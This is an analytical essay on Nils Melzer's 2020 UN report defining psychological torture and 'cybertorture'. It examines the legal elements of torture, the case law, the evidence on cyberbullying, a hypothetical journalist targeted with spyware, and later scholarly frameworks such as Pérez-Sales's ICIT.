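# Nils Melzer's 2020 UN report on psychological torture and "cybertorture"

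## How the report defines psychological torture

In early 2020 Nils Melzer, a Swiss international lawyer who was then the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, gave the UN Human Rights Council a report on psychological torture. *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020) contains a working definition of psychological torture and surveys the methods it covers. In six further paragraphs, Melzer asks whether surveillance, threats and harassment through digital technology could themselves be torture, which he tentatively calls "cybertorture".

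A Special Rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council. Melzer, who had earlier spent twelve years with the International Committee of the Red Cross, held the post from 2016 to 2022. A rapporteur can write to governments about individual cases, visit countries and publish interpretations of the law. In 2019 Melzer sent 114 such letters, some jointly with other UN experts, and made official visits to Comoros and Maldives. He could not convict anyone, order compensation or bind a state, so he presents his definitions as recommendations and asks states to adopt them in their laws and training.

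Binding obligations come from treaties, chiefly the United Nations' *Convention against Torture* of 1984. Article 1 defines torture as the intentional infliction of severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental", for a purpose such as obtaining a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing, or for a reason based on discrimination. A public official must inflict the suffering, instigate it, consent to it or acquiesce in it. Pain that arises only from lawful sanctions does not count. The Convention also prohibits cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls outside this definition ("other ill-treatment"). The distinction matters because, as Luban and Shue (2011) point out in *Mental Torture*, states must make torture a crime, while their duty regarding other ill-treatment is to prevent it.

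### Torture without marks

Although the treaty explicitly mentions mental suffering, Melzer saw a need to define psychological torture because of what governments do in practice. Many, he writes, have invested in methods that coerce or punish people without leaving readily identifiable traces. Luban, a Georgetown law professor, and Shue, an Oxford philosopher, describe how such methods developed in the United States. In the 1950s the CIA and the US military wanted to know how Communist regimes obtained patently false confessions. The research they funded showed that seemingly minor changes to a prisoner's surroundings, such as isolation, erratic schedules and lost sleep, could badly damage the personality, especially in combination. The CIA collected the findings in manuals, and the military trained its own special forces to resist such treatment. After September 2001 two psychologists persuaded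 officials to turn the resistance training into an interrogation programme. At Guantánamo, interrogators kept one detainee, Mohammed al-Qahtani, awake for twenty hours a day on 48 days out of 54.

Luban and Shue use the phrase "materialist bias" for the belief that the psychological is less real than the physical and deserves suspicion. Melzer uses their phrase to explain why officials still treat mental torture as less serious than physical torture. He reports that some states leave mental suffering out of their definitions of torture.

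The United States defined mental torture more narrowly when it ratified the Convention in 1994. It attached an "understanding" that mental suffering means "prolonged mental harm" from one of four causes: severe physical pain or the threat of it, mind-altering drugs or similar procedures, a threat of imminent death, or a threat to do such things to somebody else. Congress put the same formula into the federal torture statute. Luban and Shue call this a "substitution trick", because the drafters defined suffering by its causes and aftermath and left out the experience itself. A prisoner who spends a night certain that the guards will shoot him at dawn, and who recovers within weeks, has suffered terribly, yet the formula may not count this as torture. Luban and Shue found no defence of the formula on its merits in the legislative record, only repeated worry that foreigners might accuse American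 police of torture. Riggs objected in the *Harvard Human Rights Journal* in 2007 that the formula turns an absolute prohibition into a "wait and see" approach.

The Committee against Torture, the expert body that monitors the Convention, has twice rejected the American reading. In its *Conclusions and recommendations of the Committee against Torture* (2006), it told the United States that psychological torture covers acts that cause severe mental suffering "irrespective of their prolongation or its duration". At a hearing in 2014, a Committee member asked the American delegation how long harm had to last to be prolonged, and the Committee's *Concluding observations on the combined third to fifth periodic reports* (2014) criticised the prolonged-harm test as "a subjective non-measurable element". The Committee has no power to make the United States change its statute. In the *Sixth periodic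 report submitted by the United States of America* (2022), the government kept all its reservations and understandings and answered that the Convention lets each state choose how it criminalises torture.

The statute may cover more than Luban and Shue allowed in 2011, though. In *Personality Disruption as Mental Torture*, Luban and Newell (2020) argue that Congress wrote the clause on procedures "calculated to disrupt profoundly the senses or the personality" to target the kind of interrogation the CIA had studied and later used. On that reading, those methods are torture even under the narrow American definition.

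### The working definition

Melzer concedes that "psychological torture" is not a technical term in international law, and bases his definition on the treaty's distinction between "physical" and "mental". Psychological torture covers methods, techniques and circumstances intended or designed to inflict severe mental pain or suffering, for a purpose, "without using the conduit or effect of severe physical pain or suffering". Those that inflict severe physical pain or suffering count as physical torture, regardless of how much mental suffering they also cause.

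This definition excludes much of what people loosely call psychological torture. Waterboarding leaves no visible injury, but Melzer classes it as physical because it suffocates the victim. He also classes beatings with insulated objects and hours of forced standing as physical, and calls all three "no marks" methods. In "no touch" torture, guards never lay hands on the prisoner, but they may order him under threat to hold a painful posture or keep him in extreme cold. This is also physical torture if the bodily suffering is severe. A mock execution is psychological torture because it works through terror, without hurting the prisoner's body.

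Some methods are hard to classify as either physical or psychological torture. Luban and Shue describe waterboarding and prolonged sleep deprivation as both, since panic and the collapse of the will are as much a part of the suffering as the lack of air or the aching body. In Melzer's scheme, noise and light are classified by their intensity. Constant light that exhausts a prisoner in his cell is psychological torture, while light that blinds him is physical torture. The classification makes little legal difference, because torture is a single concept with a single prohibition. It also doesn't describe the damage, since beatings leave psychological trauma and prolonged mental suffering can injure the body or even kill. The category is useful for showing how far the prohibition extends when there is no severe physical pain.

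### The elements

The report sets no fixed measure of severity. Melzer rejects the idea that the pain must match that of organ failure, but he also excludes mere inconvenience. For cases in between, he would have judges consider the victim's age and health, the duration and purpose of the treatment, and the accumulation of stresses. A threat of overnight detention combined with verbal abuse might be severe enough to coerce a child but have no effect on a hardened offender. The UN Committee against Torture likewise says that severe suffering "cannot always be objectively assessed" and depends on the effects on each individual.

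For Melzer, severe suffering is inflicted intentionally if it was a reasonably foreseeable result of what the perpetrator purposefully did, even if the perpetrator did not want the victim to suffer. Omissions can also qualify. For example, an interrogator who withholds an addicted detainee's replacement medication until the detainee confesses is using the withdrawal symptoms as a tool.

The purposes in article 1 are examples, and Melzer reads them broadly. Unlike the other purposes, discrimination need not be anyone's aim; a link between it and the suffering is enough. Good intentions do not excuse the treatment either. He says that "conversion therapy" and the internment of dissidents for "re-education" may well be torture if the other elements are present.

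Article 1 does not mention powerlessness. Melzer and earlier rapporteurs infer it from the listed purposes and the drafting history, which imply that the victim is under the perpetrator's control. Victims are usually in custody, but a remote-controlled electric-shock belt can subjugate a person at any distance. Melzer argues that the loss of legal capacity and coercive control at home can also make a person powerless. He extends this to persecution and cyberbullying in some circumstances, and his case for cybertorture depends heavily on that extension.

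A government could abuse the exception for lawful sanctions by legalising whatever it wished to do. To prevent this, Melzer reads "lawful" to mean lawful under both national and international law. A court may imprison a witness for a set term for refusing to testify, but he regards holding her indefinitely until she gives in as psychological torture, even if national law allows it. He does not re-examine the requirement of official involvement, which he had covered in earlier reports.

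### Six needs and the torturous environment

Psychological torture, in Melzer's account, attacks basic psychological needs directly. He groups the methods under six of them:

- **Security:** forcing a prisoner to watch the real or staged killing of someone else.
- **Self-determination:** changing the times of meals and sleep without warning, so that the prisoner controls nothing.
- **Dignity and identity:** filming a detainee constantly, including on the toilet.
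- **Environmental orientation:** cutting off sight, hearing and touch with a hood, earmuffs and gloves.
- **Social and emotional rapport:** solitary confinement for more than 15 days in a row.
- **Communal trust:** arbitrary detention that no court or complaints body is willing to correct.

Melzer offers the list as a teaching aid and admits that the groups overlap. Luban and Shue instead follow Almerindo Ojeda's list of thirteen forms of psychological torture, which includes prolonged standing and food deprivation. Melzer would call these methods physical if the bodily suffering was severe.

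In practice torturers combine methods, and a combination can be torture even when none of its parts would be. Melzer calls such a combination a "torturous environment", adapting a term from the psychiatrist Pau Pérez-Sales. Public insults, for instance, may be no more than a criminal offence. But if a state organises the vilification and adds arbitrary detention, constant surveillance, threats and a systematic denial of justice, the combination could be torture if it inflicts enough suffering as a whole. Melzer's view is supported by a 2002 ruling of the International Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which held that torture can result from an accumulation of acts which "taken individually and out of context, may seem harmless".

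Melzer allows that some of the stresses in the environment may be outside the torturer's control, and that the torturer may not even consciously exploit them. But the more the environment includes, the harder it is to say what any one official did and intended.

### Severity or purpose

In paragraph 30, Melzer distinguishes torture from other ill-treatment by the purpose of the conduct, the perpetrator's intention and the victim's powerlessness, not by the intensity of the suffering. A 1975 UN declaration describes torture as an "aggravated" form of ill-treatment. (Melzer's footnote attributes the word to article 1 of the Convention, where it does not appear.) In Melzer's view, torture is aggravated by the wrong of using a person's suffering as an instrument.

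The reasoning in the leading European judgment, *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), conflicts with Melzer's paragraph 30. In 1971 the police in Northern Ireland used five techniques on fourteen detainees: hooding, continuous noise, standing against a wall, and deprivation of sleep and of food and drink. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the police had applied them in combination, with premeditation and for hours at a stretch, to extract confessions and information. It also accepted that the techniques caused intense suffering and acute psychiatric disturbances. Every factor on Melzer's list was present, but the Court found inhuman and degrading treatment rather than torture, because the suffering lacked the "particular intensity and cruelty" the word implies. Melzer cites the judgment in a footnote to support the cumulative assessment of methods, without mentioning the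 conflict.

The ruling was controversial. The European Commission of Human Rights, which examined the case first, had found torture, and the British government did not contest that finding before the Court. In a separate opinion (available on Lexploria), Judge Evrigenis complained that the majority had placed torture "very high up on the scale of intensity". But in 2018 the Court refused to revise the judgment (Law and Pluralism, *Ireland v. The United Kingdom*). Its later case law gives purpose a larger role but keeps intensity as part of the test. *Inhuman Treatment*, on legalblog.ie, summarises that test as severity plus "a purposive element". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, lists "nature, purpose and severity" together. The Raoul Wallenberg Institute's 2021 guidelines for judges and prosecutors, *The Element of Severe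 Pain in the Definition of Torture*, still put severity at the core of the definition.

Melzer's best reply is based on the treaty text. The European Court was applying a different treaty, which prohibits torture without defining it. Article 1 of the Convention against Torture defines it and requires severe suffering, but does not say that other ill-treatment must cause less. Someone whom the authorities carelessly leave in an appalling cell may suffer as much as someone under interrogation, and purpose explains why only the interrogation is torture. A test of intensity also encourages governments to keep suffering just below the threshold. Luban and Shue describe how US Justice Department lawyers approved keeping prisoners awake for up to 180 hours, and treated constant observation of the prisoner as a guarantee that the suffering would stop short of torture.

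Purpose therefore matters, but so does intensity. Three paragraphs later, Melzer writes of intentional and purposeful mental harm "below the threshold of torture". If such harm can fall below the threshold even when the victim is powerless, it must be because the harm is not severe enough. He also reads the list of purposes so broadly that almost any deliberate abuse of a powerless person would qualify, so the distinction between torture and other abuse depends more heavily on severity. Paragraph 30 is therefore defensible only as a more modest claim than its wording suggests, namely that purpose and intention decide whether severe suffering is torture but cannot make less severe suffering torture. Even this is a proposal about a disputed question. *Torture and progress, past and promised* (2023) warns more generally that human rights lawyers have been too quick to announce progress in the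 recognition of non-physical torture.

### Harm that nobody feels

In paragraph 33, Melzer maintains that treatment can meet the threshold of severe mental suffering through "objectively inflicted mental harm alone". For example, interrogators could meet it by giving a detainee a drug that dismantles his personality, even if he stays calm throughout. Melzer points to the Inter-American torture convention, which covers methods intended to obliterate the victim's personality "even if they do not cause physical pain or mental anguish". He also worries that advances in pharmacology and neurotechnology will let torturers suppress the experience of suffering and still achieve their ends.

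But article 1 refers to pain or suffering, and harm that nobody feels is hard to recognise as suffering. Luban and Shue, on whom Melzer relies for the materialist bias, argue emphatically that what makes mental states suffering is how they feel, "not their causes and not their effects". Replacing experience with harm looks like the same substitution they criticise in American law. The Inter-American text can also support either side, since it shows that states which wanted to cover unfelt harm said so expressly.

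Melzer can answer that his rule can only widen protection, because he adds harm as an alternative to pain or suffering, whereas the United States made it a requirement. Luban and Shue also locate the special evil of mental torture in the attempt to break down and occupy the victim's personality, which a drug might do painlessly. That is a strong moral argument for treating such cases as torture, but it still stretches the words "pain or suffering". The broader reading is also less necessary than it seems. If a drug only erases the memory, the victim did suffer at the time, and the ordinary definition applies. If the victim felt nothing, Melzer accepts that the act would almost always be prohibited anyway as other ill-treatment.

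### "Knew or should have known"

Paragraph 34 excludes "purely negligent conduct" from psychological torture. But in the conclusions, at paragraph 84(d), Melzer says intention is present wherever the perpetrator "knew or should have known" that severe mental suffering would result in the ordinary course of events. Lawyers usually use "should have known" to describe negligence. An official who honestly failed to foresee suffering they should have foreseen therefore seems to commit torture under paragraph 84(d) but not under paragraph 34.

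Melzer's objective test can be partly reconciled with the requirement of intent. He still requires purposeful conduct, so a prison doctor who forgets a patient's medication is not a torturer. The test applies only to whether someone who set out to coerce or punish should have realised how severe the result would be. That is a reasonable rule for deciding whether a state has broken its obligations, because otherwise officials could protect themselves by not asking what their methods do to people. It also avoids the opposite error in the American statute, which requires a specific intent to cause lasting harm and so, in Luban and Shue's view, exonerates all but the most sadistic torturers.

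The rule is much harder to defend in the criminal trial of an individual. Article 1 requires that the suffering itself be inflicted intentionally, and a defendant who never foresaw severe suffering did not intend it in any usual sense. Melzer does not distinguish between the two settings, and asks states to adopt his definitions throughout their legal systems. This matters most in collective abuse, where many people each contribute a little to a victim's distress. Paragraph 34 sets a stricter standard for such abuse than the conclusions do, assigning responsibility to those who contribute "knowingly and purposefully".

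## Melzer's argument that digital abuse can be torture

Melzer applies these elements to digital technology in paragraphs 71 to 76, which fill less than two pages of his report to the UN Human Rights Council. The Council had repeatedly discussed human rights on the internet, but Melzer writes that it had treated torture mainly as something governments did to people to stop them speaking online, and never as something a government could commit through the technology. He finds this surprising, because cyberspace offers "a vast power asymmetry, virtually guaranteed anonymity and almost complete impunity". He argues that states, companies and organised criminals can inflict severe suffering on countless people by digital means, and "may well decide" to do so for the purposes that define torture.

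Melzer explores, briefly and "in a preliminary manner", whether cybertorture is conceivable and what its "basic contours" would be. He does not find that any government has committed it.

### Technology as an aid and as a method

In many of Melzer's examples, technology only assists torture that people carry out by other means. Security services pass surveillance material and instructions to interrogators. Torturers circulate recordings of torture or murder to intimidate others, and guards can trigger a prisoner's stun belt from a distance. According to Privacy International's *…it can protect us from torture*, the French firm Amesys supplied Libya's intelligence services in 2007 with systems that could allegedly intercept all phone and internet traffic in the country, and Muammar Gaddafi's regime used the technology to target and arrest people. Such cases need no new concept of torture,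 because if interrogators beat a man they located through his phone, the beating is the torture.

Melzer also argues that technology can itself inflict severe mental suffering, or contribute to it, without acting on the victim's body. He lists intimidation, harassment, surveillance, public shaming, defamation, and the "appropriation, deletion or manipulation of information". He gives no example of the last, but an official might erase a refugee's identity records or plant forged messages in a dissident's account. Because "cybertorture" covers both using technology to assist torture and using it to inflict torture, evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence of the other. There is plenty of evidence that technology helps torturers. Whether online threats and exposure can amount to torture by themselves is a separate and harder question.

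Some of the devices Melzer mentions are speculative. He says that torturers could "conceivably" use nanotechnology or neurotechnology, but he cites a US military research programme rather than a case of abuse. He includes artificial intelligence in two lists of emerging technologies. In paragraph 32, he names it and robotics among the advances that might one day let torturers suppress the experience of suffering, and he adds that "human enhancement" might change the mental resilience of victims and perpetrators. In paragraph 76, he asks that the interpretation of the prohibition of torture evolve with these technologies. He does not describe in either paragraph how anyone would torture a person with artificial intelligence, and he offers no evidence that such methods exist.

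### The argument in paragraph 75

Melzer's case for treating online abuse as a method of torture is almost entirely in paragraph 75, and runs as follows:

1. People whom others systematically target with surveillance and harassment online generally have no effective means of defence or escape.
2. "At least in this respect", they are often in a situation of powerlessness comparable to physical custody.
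3. The perpetrator's absence and anonymity may make the victim feel even more helpless, much as a blindfold or hood does during physical torture.
4. Public exposure and defamation can be just as traumatic as direct humiliation in a closed room.
5. Cyberbullying, which is far more limited than a state campaign, already causes serious psychological harm.
6. "Arguably, therefore", systematic threats and harassment sponsored by a government leave the victim effectively powerless and "may well" cause severe mental suffering.

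The conclusion concerns only powerlessness and severity. Intention, purpose and official involvement would still need proof in each case. The comparison between anonymity and a blindfold is also limited, because a blindfolded prisoner is already in the guard's custody and the blindfold makes him more helpless. Anonymity may do the same to someone who is already helpless, but it does not put anyone in the perpetrator's power.

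In 2017, three years before Melzer's report, Newbery and Dehghantanha compared online abuse with the treaty definition of torture in *A Torture-Free Cyber Space*, which Melzer cites in support of his final step. Newbery had written a book on British interrogation techniques, and Dehghantanha had published on digital forensics. They argued that cyberbullying, leaked photographs, identity theft and phishing emails can all cause severe suffering, and that the people responsible often mean to intimidate, coerce or extract information. They thought official involvement was the hardest element to prove, because attackers can easily hide their tracks, but they still considered cybertorture "highly likely to happen". They also pointed out that people might have used letters and phone calls for the same purpose in the past.

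Much of Newbery and Dehghantanha's evidence consists of news stories, including reports of people who killed themselves after a leak or an internet scam. A suicide may show how terribly one person suffered, but it does not show that severe suffering was a foreseeable result of the act, as Melzer's definition requires. They also suggest that many phishing emails could meet the tests of pain and intention, because they threaten people with debts or court cases. Without the requirement of official involvement, that would make a very common fraud torture. They say that the victim need not be a prisoner, but do not treat powerlessness as a separate requirement. Melzer's main addition is to argue that people outside custody can meet that requirement.

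### What the cyberbullying studies show

Melzer, citing two papers, says studies show that cyberbullying can leave its victims depressed, isolated, anxious and stressed to an "extremely elevated and prolonged" degree, and that it makes suicide significantly more likely.

John, Glendenning and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Harm, Suicidal Behaviours, and Cyberbullying in Children and Young People*, reviewed 26 studies of 156,384 people under 25 and pooled the results where they could. Compared with other young people, victims of cyberbullying had 2.35 times the odds of self-harm, 2.15 times the odds of suicidal thoughts and 2.57 times the odds of a suicide attempt. These differences are substantial, though only a minority of victims had these outcomes. If 5 per cent of other young people had attempted suicide, for instance, the last figure would imply about 12 per cent among victims.

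John and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish cause. Of the 33 articles they reviewed, 28 reported surveys that questioned people only once, so it is possible that young people who were already harming themselves were more likely to be bullied. Results varied widely between studies, and many researchers had measured cyberbullying with a single yes-or-no question. Most studies could not separate cyberbullying from face-to-face bullying, a serious problem because some research finds that over 85 per cent of those involved in cyberbullying are also involved in traditional bullying. The few studies that took face-to-face bullying into account found a stronger link with self-harm, at 3.09 times the odds. None of the studies measured suicide itself as a separate outcome. The review therefore supports a link with suicidal thoughts and attempts, but Melzer's statement that cyberbullying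 "significantly increases" the risk of suicide goes further than the evidence.

For *The emotional impact of bullying and cyberbullying on victims*, Ortega, Elipe and colleagues (2012) gave a questionnaire to 5,862 adolescents in Italy, Spain and England. They collected the data in 2007 and 2008, before Instagram existed. Victims of bullying by mobile phone reported emotions similar to those of victims of direct bullying, while the emotions of victims bullied on the internet were closer to those of victims of indirect bullying, such as spreading rumours. This gives some support to Melzer's view that humiliation from a distance can hurt as humiliation in person does. But comparing victims' emotions does not establish that their distress was extreme or prolonged. In a separate paper, *The emotional responses of victims of cyberbullying*, Ortega, Elipe and Monks (2012) note that some victims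 of bullying suffer while others report indifference.

More recent reviews also find that reactions differ. *Cyberbullying and Cyberhate as Two Interlinked Instances of Cyber-Aggression in Adolescence* (2022) cites studies linking online victimisation to distress, depression and stress. One found a slight but statistically significant link with trauma symptoms. In another, 13.7 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men reported feeling stressed by online bullying. Researchers also measure very different things under the same name. Among the studies in *Study of the Relationship Between Cyberbullying and Mental Health in Adolescents* (2026), the share of victims ranges from about 2 per cent in a Norwegian sample to 68 per cent in an Italian one.

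All of this research is on young people, but Melzer uses it to support a claim about state persecution, whose targets are often adults. His own account of severity makes this hard to justify, since he says that a threat that could coerce a child may have little or no effect on an adult. Adults can suffer badly from online abuse. Transgender and gender-diverse participants in *A Phenomenological Investigation into Cyberbullying as Experienced by People Identifying as Transgender*, some of them in their thirties, described reactions ranging from sadness to feeling suicidal. But such testimony cannot show how common these reactions are.

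A government's threats are also more frightening than a classmate's because a government can, for example, arrest the victim's relatives. Studies of school bullying do not measure that fear, but they make it plausible that a state campaign could cause severe suffering. Melzer claims little more than this when he writes "may well". Showing that a particular campaign caused such suffering would require evidence about the person it targeted.

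### Logging off

Unlike a prisoner, who cannot leave the cell, someone facing abuse online can close an account, change phones, move house or go to the police. If torture really requires powerlessness, abuse of people who still have these options ought not to qualify.

Melzer answers that these options generally don't work for people under systematic attack. John and colleagues similarly observe that bullies can reach teenagers at home at any hour, and that messages often pile up while teenagers stay off a site. Logging off does not stop a lie from spreading among colleagues and neighbours or protect a relative whom the perpetrator has threatened. A journalist or activist who leaves the internet may also lose their work and most of their contacts, which may be what the government wanted.

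He also compares online persecution with coercive control, which he had examined in a report on domestic violence, *Relevance of the prohibition of torture…* (2019). An abusive husband may cut his wife off from friends, take her money and control her daily routine until she has no realistic way to leave, even though she isn't locked in. Melzer argues that such abuse is torture if the husband purposefully inflicts severe suffering on a powerless victim, so in his view a victim can be powerless without being imprisoned.

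But the husband controls his wife's daily life, and a distant harasser may not have that kind of control. In a 2017 report for the United Nations, Melzer had defined victims as powerless only if they have come under the perpetrator's "direct physical or equivalent control" and have lost the capacity to resist or escape. He repeats both conditions in paragraph 40 of the 2020 report, but in paragraph 75 he argues only that victims cannot defend themselves or escape. The definition in the conclusions, at paragraph 84(c), also refers to the inability to escape or resist. It includes coercive control, cyberbullying and persecution among the ways this can come about, but does not make control a condition.

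The difference matters because people often cannot escape suffering that others cause them. If newspapers falsely accuse a politician of theft, he cannot make readers forget it, but the editors do not control him. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court keeps the condition of control, and defines torture as a crime against humanity only where the victim is "in the custody or under the control of the accused". If control is necessary, surveillance and defamation will rarely amount to torture by themselves. Serious threats give Melzer a much stronger case, because someone who can have a woman's brother arrested has power over her wherever she lives.

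### An exiled journalist

Suppose a journalist has fled abroad after exposing corruption in her country's army. The security service infects her phone with spyware and reads her messages for months. Anonymous accounts then publish her private photographs and call her a paid foreign agent. They tell her that her brother, who stayed behind, will go to prison unless she retracts her story.

Real journalists have been targeted with spyware, although this case is invented. The International Commission of Jurists (2021) reports that forensic tests found Pegasus, a commercial spyware program, on the phones of two founders of the Indian news site The Wire. It also reports that Amnesty International found signs of Pegasus targeting on the phone of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist sentenced to six years in prison in 2021.

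The spyware causes the exiled journalist no suffering while she is unaware of it, but it supplies the photographs and her brother's address for the later threats. Once she sees her private messages made public, the surveillance becomes part of what she suffers, and a court following Melzer would assess the whole campaign together. Her suffering could be severe enough for torture if she spends months unable to sleep or work and thinks of suicide, but it would not be if she is furious for a week and carries on reporting.

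Purpose is easy to show if the service wants a retraction, since article 1 lists coercion. Article 1 also lists obtaining information, but a service that only wants to identify her sources does so by stealth and has no need to make her suffer. Intention depends on what each participant knew. An officer who orders the campaign after reading about her earlier breakdown can foresee the result, but a contractor who writes one insulting post, unaware of the rest, does not knowingly contribute to it.

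Whether she is powerless depends most on her brother's position. If the police can arrest him at any time, she gains nothing by closing her accounts. She still has ways to resist if her family is safe abroad, the local police protect her, and a new phone ends the surveillance.

She would also have to connect the campaign to the state. A forensic test may find spyware without revealing who ordered its use, and the anonymous accounts could belong to officers, contractors or volunteers. This anonymity deepens her helplessness and also makes her case harder to prove. If volunteers acted alone, article 1 would apply only if officials consented or acquiesced. Melzer does not work through this problem in the cybertorture paragraphs, but he had written in the domestic violence report that a state acquiesces in private torture when it fails to exercise due diligence to prevent, investigate and punish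 it.

Her exile also complicates the case, because many human rights treaties bind a state only towards people within its jurisdiction. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *International human rights law*, Costa Rica holds that a state's jurisdiction extends to any rights whose enjoyment it effectively controls, regardless of physical proximity. A government with a narrower view could deny that it owed her anything once she had left. It could hardly rely on the exception for lawful sanctions, since anonymous threats are not a lawful penalty.

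The case fits Melzer's definition well if officers planned the campaign, the threat to her brother was credible, and she suffered severely for months. Without the threat, the spying and defamation would still violate her privacy and might be other ill-treatment. They would be torture only if being unable to escape counts as powerlessness even when the perpetrator does not control the victim.

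## How scholars have extended and disputed the idea

Melzer took part of his argument from the psychiatrist Pau Pérez-Sales. Melzer's UN report cites a draft by Pérez-Sales on the internet and torture for its claim that public exposure can be as traumatic as humiliation in a closed room. Pérez-Sales, editor-in-chief of the *Torture Journal*, published the finished version there in 2020 with the criminal lawyer Laia Serra. They proposed the concept of Internet and Communications Ill-Treatment and Torture (ICIT).

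Unlike Melzer's cybertorture, ICIT includes ill-treatment other than torture, but it covers only psychological and emotional suffering. Cybertorture also includes the use of technology to assist physical torture. ICIT's definition repeats the Convention's purposes and its requirement of official involvement, but drops the word "severe". A government smear campaign that causes real but bearable distress could therefore be ICIT without being torture.

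### Fear and shame

According to Pérez-Sales and Serra, online abuse causes suffering by creating fear or by attacking a person's identity. Threats and constant surveillance create fear, and the attacker's anonymity makes it worse because people cannot prepare for a danger they cannot see. Stolen secrets and public smears attack identity, and the main emotion they cause is shame. A prisoner humiliated by a few guards may feel rage and want justice, but people shamed in front of everyone they know tend to withdraw. Search engines also keep the material available, so the shame can return at any time.

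Their fullest example is "H", a nurse in Nicaragua who treated injured anti-government protesters. By their account, she lost her job, and a government agency flooded her contacts with messages calling her a terrorist. It also released intimate details from her student days and a photo collage in which she seemed to hold a weapon. Government supporters harassed her at her next workplace, which dismissed her too. She deleted her accounts and moved to another town, but she still received death threats by phone and went into exile.

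H's story shows why logging off may not help. But much of what hurt her happened offline, so her case is better evidence for Melzer's idea of a torturous environment than for torture through the internet alone. Pérez-Sales and Serra also blame the agency without giving their evidence, although they write that H could not identify the source of the attacks.

They acknowledge that nobody had yet studied how much suffering ICIT causes. They interpret the review by John and colleagues as showing two to three times the risk of suicide, which the review did not measure. They also praise Melzer's letters about Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, as a landmark for the recognition of ICIT. They rely on the same two studies of cyberbullying as Melzer, and he cited their draft, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

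### Coercion without contact

Pérez-Sales revised the concept in *Coercion without contact* (2026). He explains that he and Serra had concentrated on the harassment of individuals, before generative AI and commercial spyware had their present effect. He now wants to include harm to whole groups. For any technology, he asks which human need it attacks (the target), how it causes harm (the method) and where people use it (the site). Surveillance, for example, can affect people very differently in a prison, a refugee camp and a home.

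He sorts the practices into three overlapping domains. Mental-directed interventions monitor or alter mental states, for instance by recording brain signals during an interrogation. Social control uses tools such as face recognition, risk scores and internet shutdowns to make people easy to identify, track and exclude. Social influence covers propaganda, covert persuasion, harassment and smears. Most of the cybertorture methods Melzer describes belong to social control or social influence.

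Officials can use spyware for social control, by mapping a person's contacts or collecting material for blackmail. It also frightens people who only suspect that it is on their phones. Pérez-Sales calls this state "radical uncertainty" and counts it as a source of severe suffering. By that reasoning, spyware could harm people who were never spied on, but a court would still have to find that officials had done something to them.

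Generative AI allows harassers to fabricate chats, clone voices and make deepfakes of a particular person. Pérez-Sales also argues that AI can link surveillance to propaganda by building profiles from personal data, tailoring messages to them, and collecting people's reactions as new data. He also describes interrogation software that would recommend schedules and the order of questions to put the most pressure on a detainee, but he names no case in which interrogators have used it.

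Pérez-Sales cites a 2016 review by the US government's High-Value Detainee Interrogation Group, which found no technology that reliably distinguishes truth from deception in realistic conditions. But an unreliable lie detector can still be coercive, since a detainee it wrongly marks as lying may face severe consequences.

Pérez-Sales's most ambitious proposal is that the threshold for torture is often less about immediate pain than about cumulative harm to a person's agency, identity and relationships. Courts can accept much of this without changing the definition, because someone who has lived for years in fear, cut off from friends, is suffering even if no doctor can name an illness. But he also suggests that painless neurotechnology might count as torture if it breaks a person's will. This faces the same obstacle as Melzer's paragraph 33, because article 1 requires severe pain or suffering.

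### Criteria without a fixed threshold

Pérez-Sales offers six criteria for judging when coercion becomes other ill-treatment or torture. Two are core criteria:

- whether the practice causes severe suffering or serious and lasting harm
- whether someone deliberately causes it, for a purpose such as coercion or punishment

The other four are aggravating factors:

- a marked imbalance of power
- concealment that makes the harm hard to trace or contest
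- permanent effects with little chance of redress
- harm to a whole community

No single criterion is decisive, and he says that no fixed threshold separates permissible coercion from ill-treatment, or ill-treatment from torture. Under his scheme, measures such as electronic tagging and automated border screening are not torture in themselves, but they may contribute to cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment if they cause prolonged isolation, fear or uncertainty.

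The criteria differ from both Melzer and the Convention. Melzer requires powerlessness, while Pérez-Sales treats an imbalance of power as something that makes coercion worse. None of the six criteria covers the involvement of a public official, although he accepts elsewhere in the editorial that the Convention ties torture to state action. He also suggests that harm to a community may amount to ill-treatment even where individual suffering is hard to isolate or prove, whereas article 1 refers to suffering inflicted on "a person". The criteria could help a doctor or prison monitor describe how serious a situation is, but a court cannot use them to determine whether it meets the legal definition of torture.

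### Old rights, new rights or a new framework

Scholars also disagree about whether existing human rights law can deal with such practices. Pérez-Sales's *Coercion without contact* sets out three positions, two of which come largely from the debate about neurotechnology.

Ligthart, who has written on brain-reading in criminal justice, holds that existing rights are enough if courts interpret them precisely. The prohibition of ill-treatment, the privilege against self-incrimination, privacy and freedom of thought would already restrict many coercive uses of brain-reading. On this view, the device matters less than the kind of information the authorities obtain, how much cooperation they need from the person and how they compel it.

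Scholars including Ienca, Andorno and Bublitz want explicit protection for the mind, under names such as "cognitive liberty" and "mental privacy". They argue that the drafters of the older rights were not thinking of devices that can reach neural processes directly. Their proposals all hold that nobody should force people to reveal their thoughts, punish them for their thoughts or impermissibly alter those thoughts.

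Teo sees a deeper mismatch between human rights law and the harms of AI systems. The law is suited to distinct, observable violations with an identifiable cause close to them in time, but AI harms often build up slowly and involve many organisations. Pérez-Sales connects this with his own idea of a torturing environment, in which no single act explains the suffering.

These positions matter to different victims. The exiled journalist in the earlier example would gain little from protection against brain-reading. Existing law already covers the threats and the theft of her photographs, and her main problem is proof. Teo's criticism applies better to someone whom automated systems repeatedly refuse a visa, a job and a bank account. But such a case is very hard to describe as torture, because no official intended to hurt that person. A new framework might give them a remedy, but it would have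 to come from outside the law on torture.

### Whether the word stretches too far

Melzer says the interpretation of torture should evolve with technology. Ergün Cakal, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen's law faculty, doubts that courts have kept up with changing methods of torture as well as lawyers believe. In *Torture and progress, past and promised*, he cites Melzer's report as an example of the belief that courts should keep up, and then examines the case law.

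According to Cakal, the European Commission found torture in the Northern Ireland case in 1976, and there was no further finding of torture in the European system until 1996. By April 2022 the European Court had found torture in 108 cases. In *Selmouni v. France* (1999) it announced that acts it once called inhuman treatment might count as torture in future. Later judgments cite *Selmouni* 386 times, but only a handful cite it for that principle. None of the international decisions Cakal reviewed found torture on the basis of mental suffering alone. Online threats and exposure, without custody or violence, would be even harder to establish as torture.

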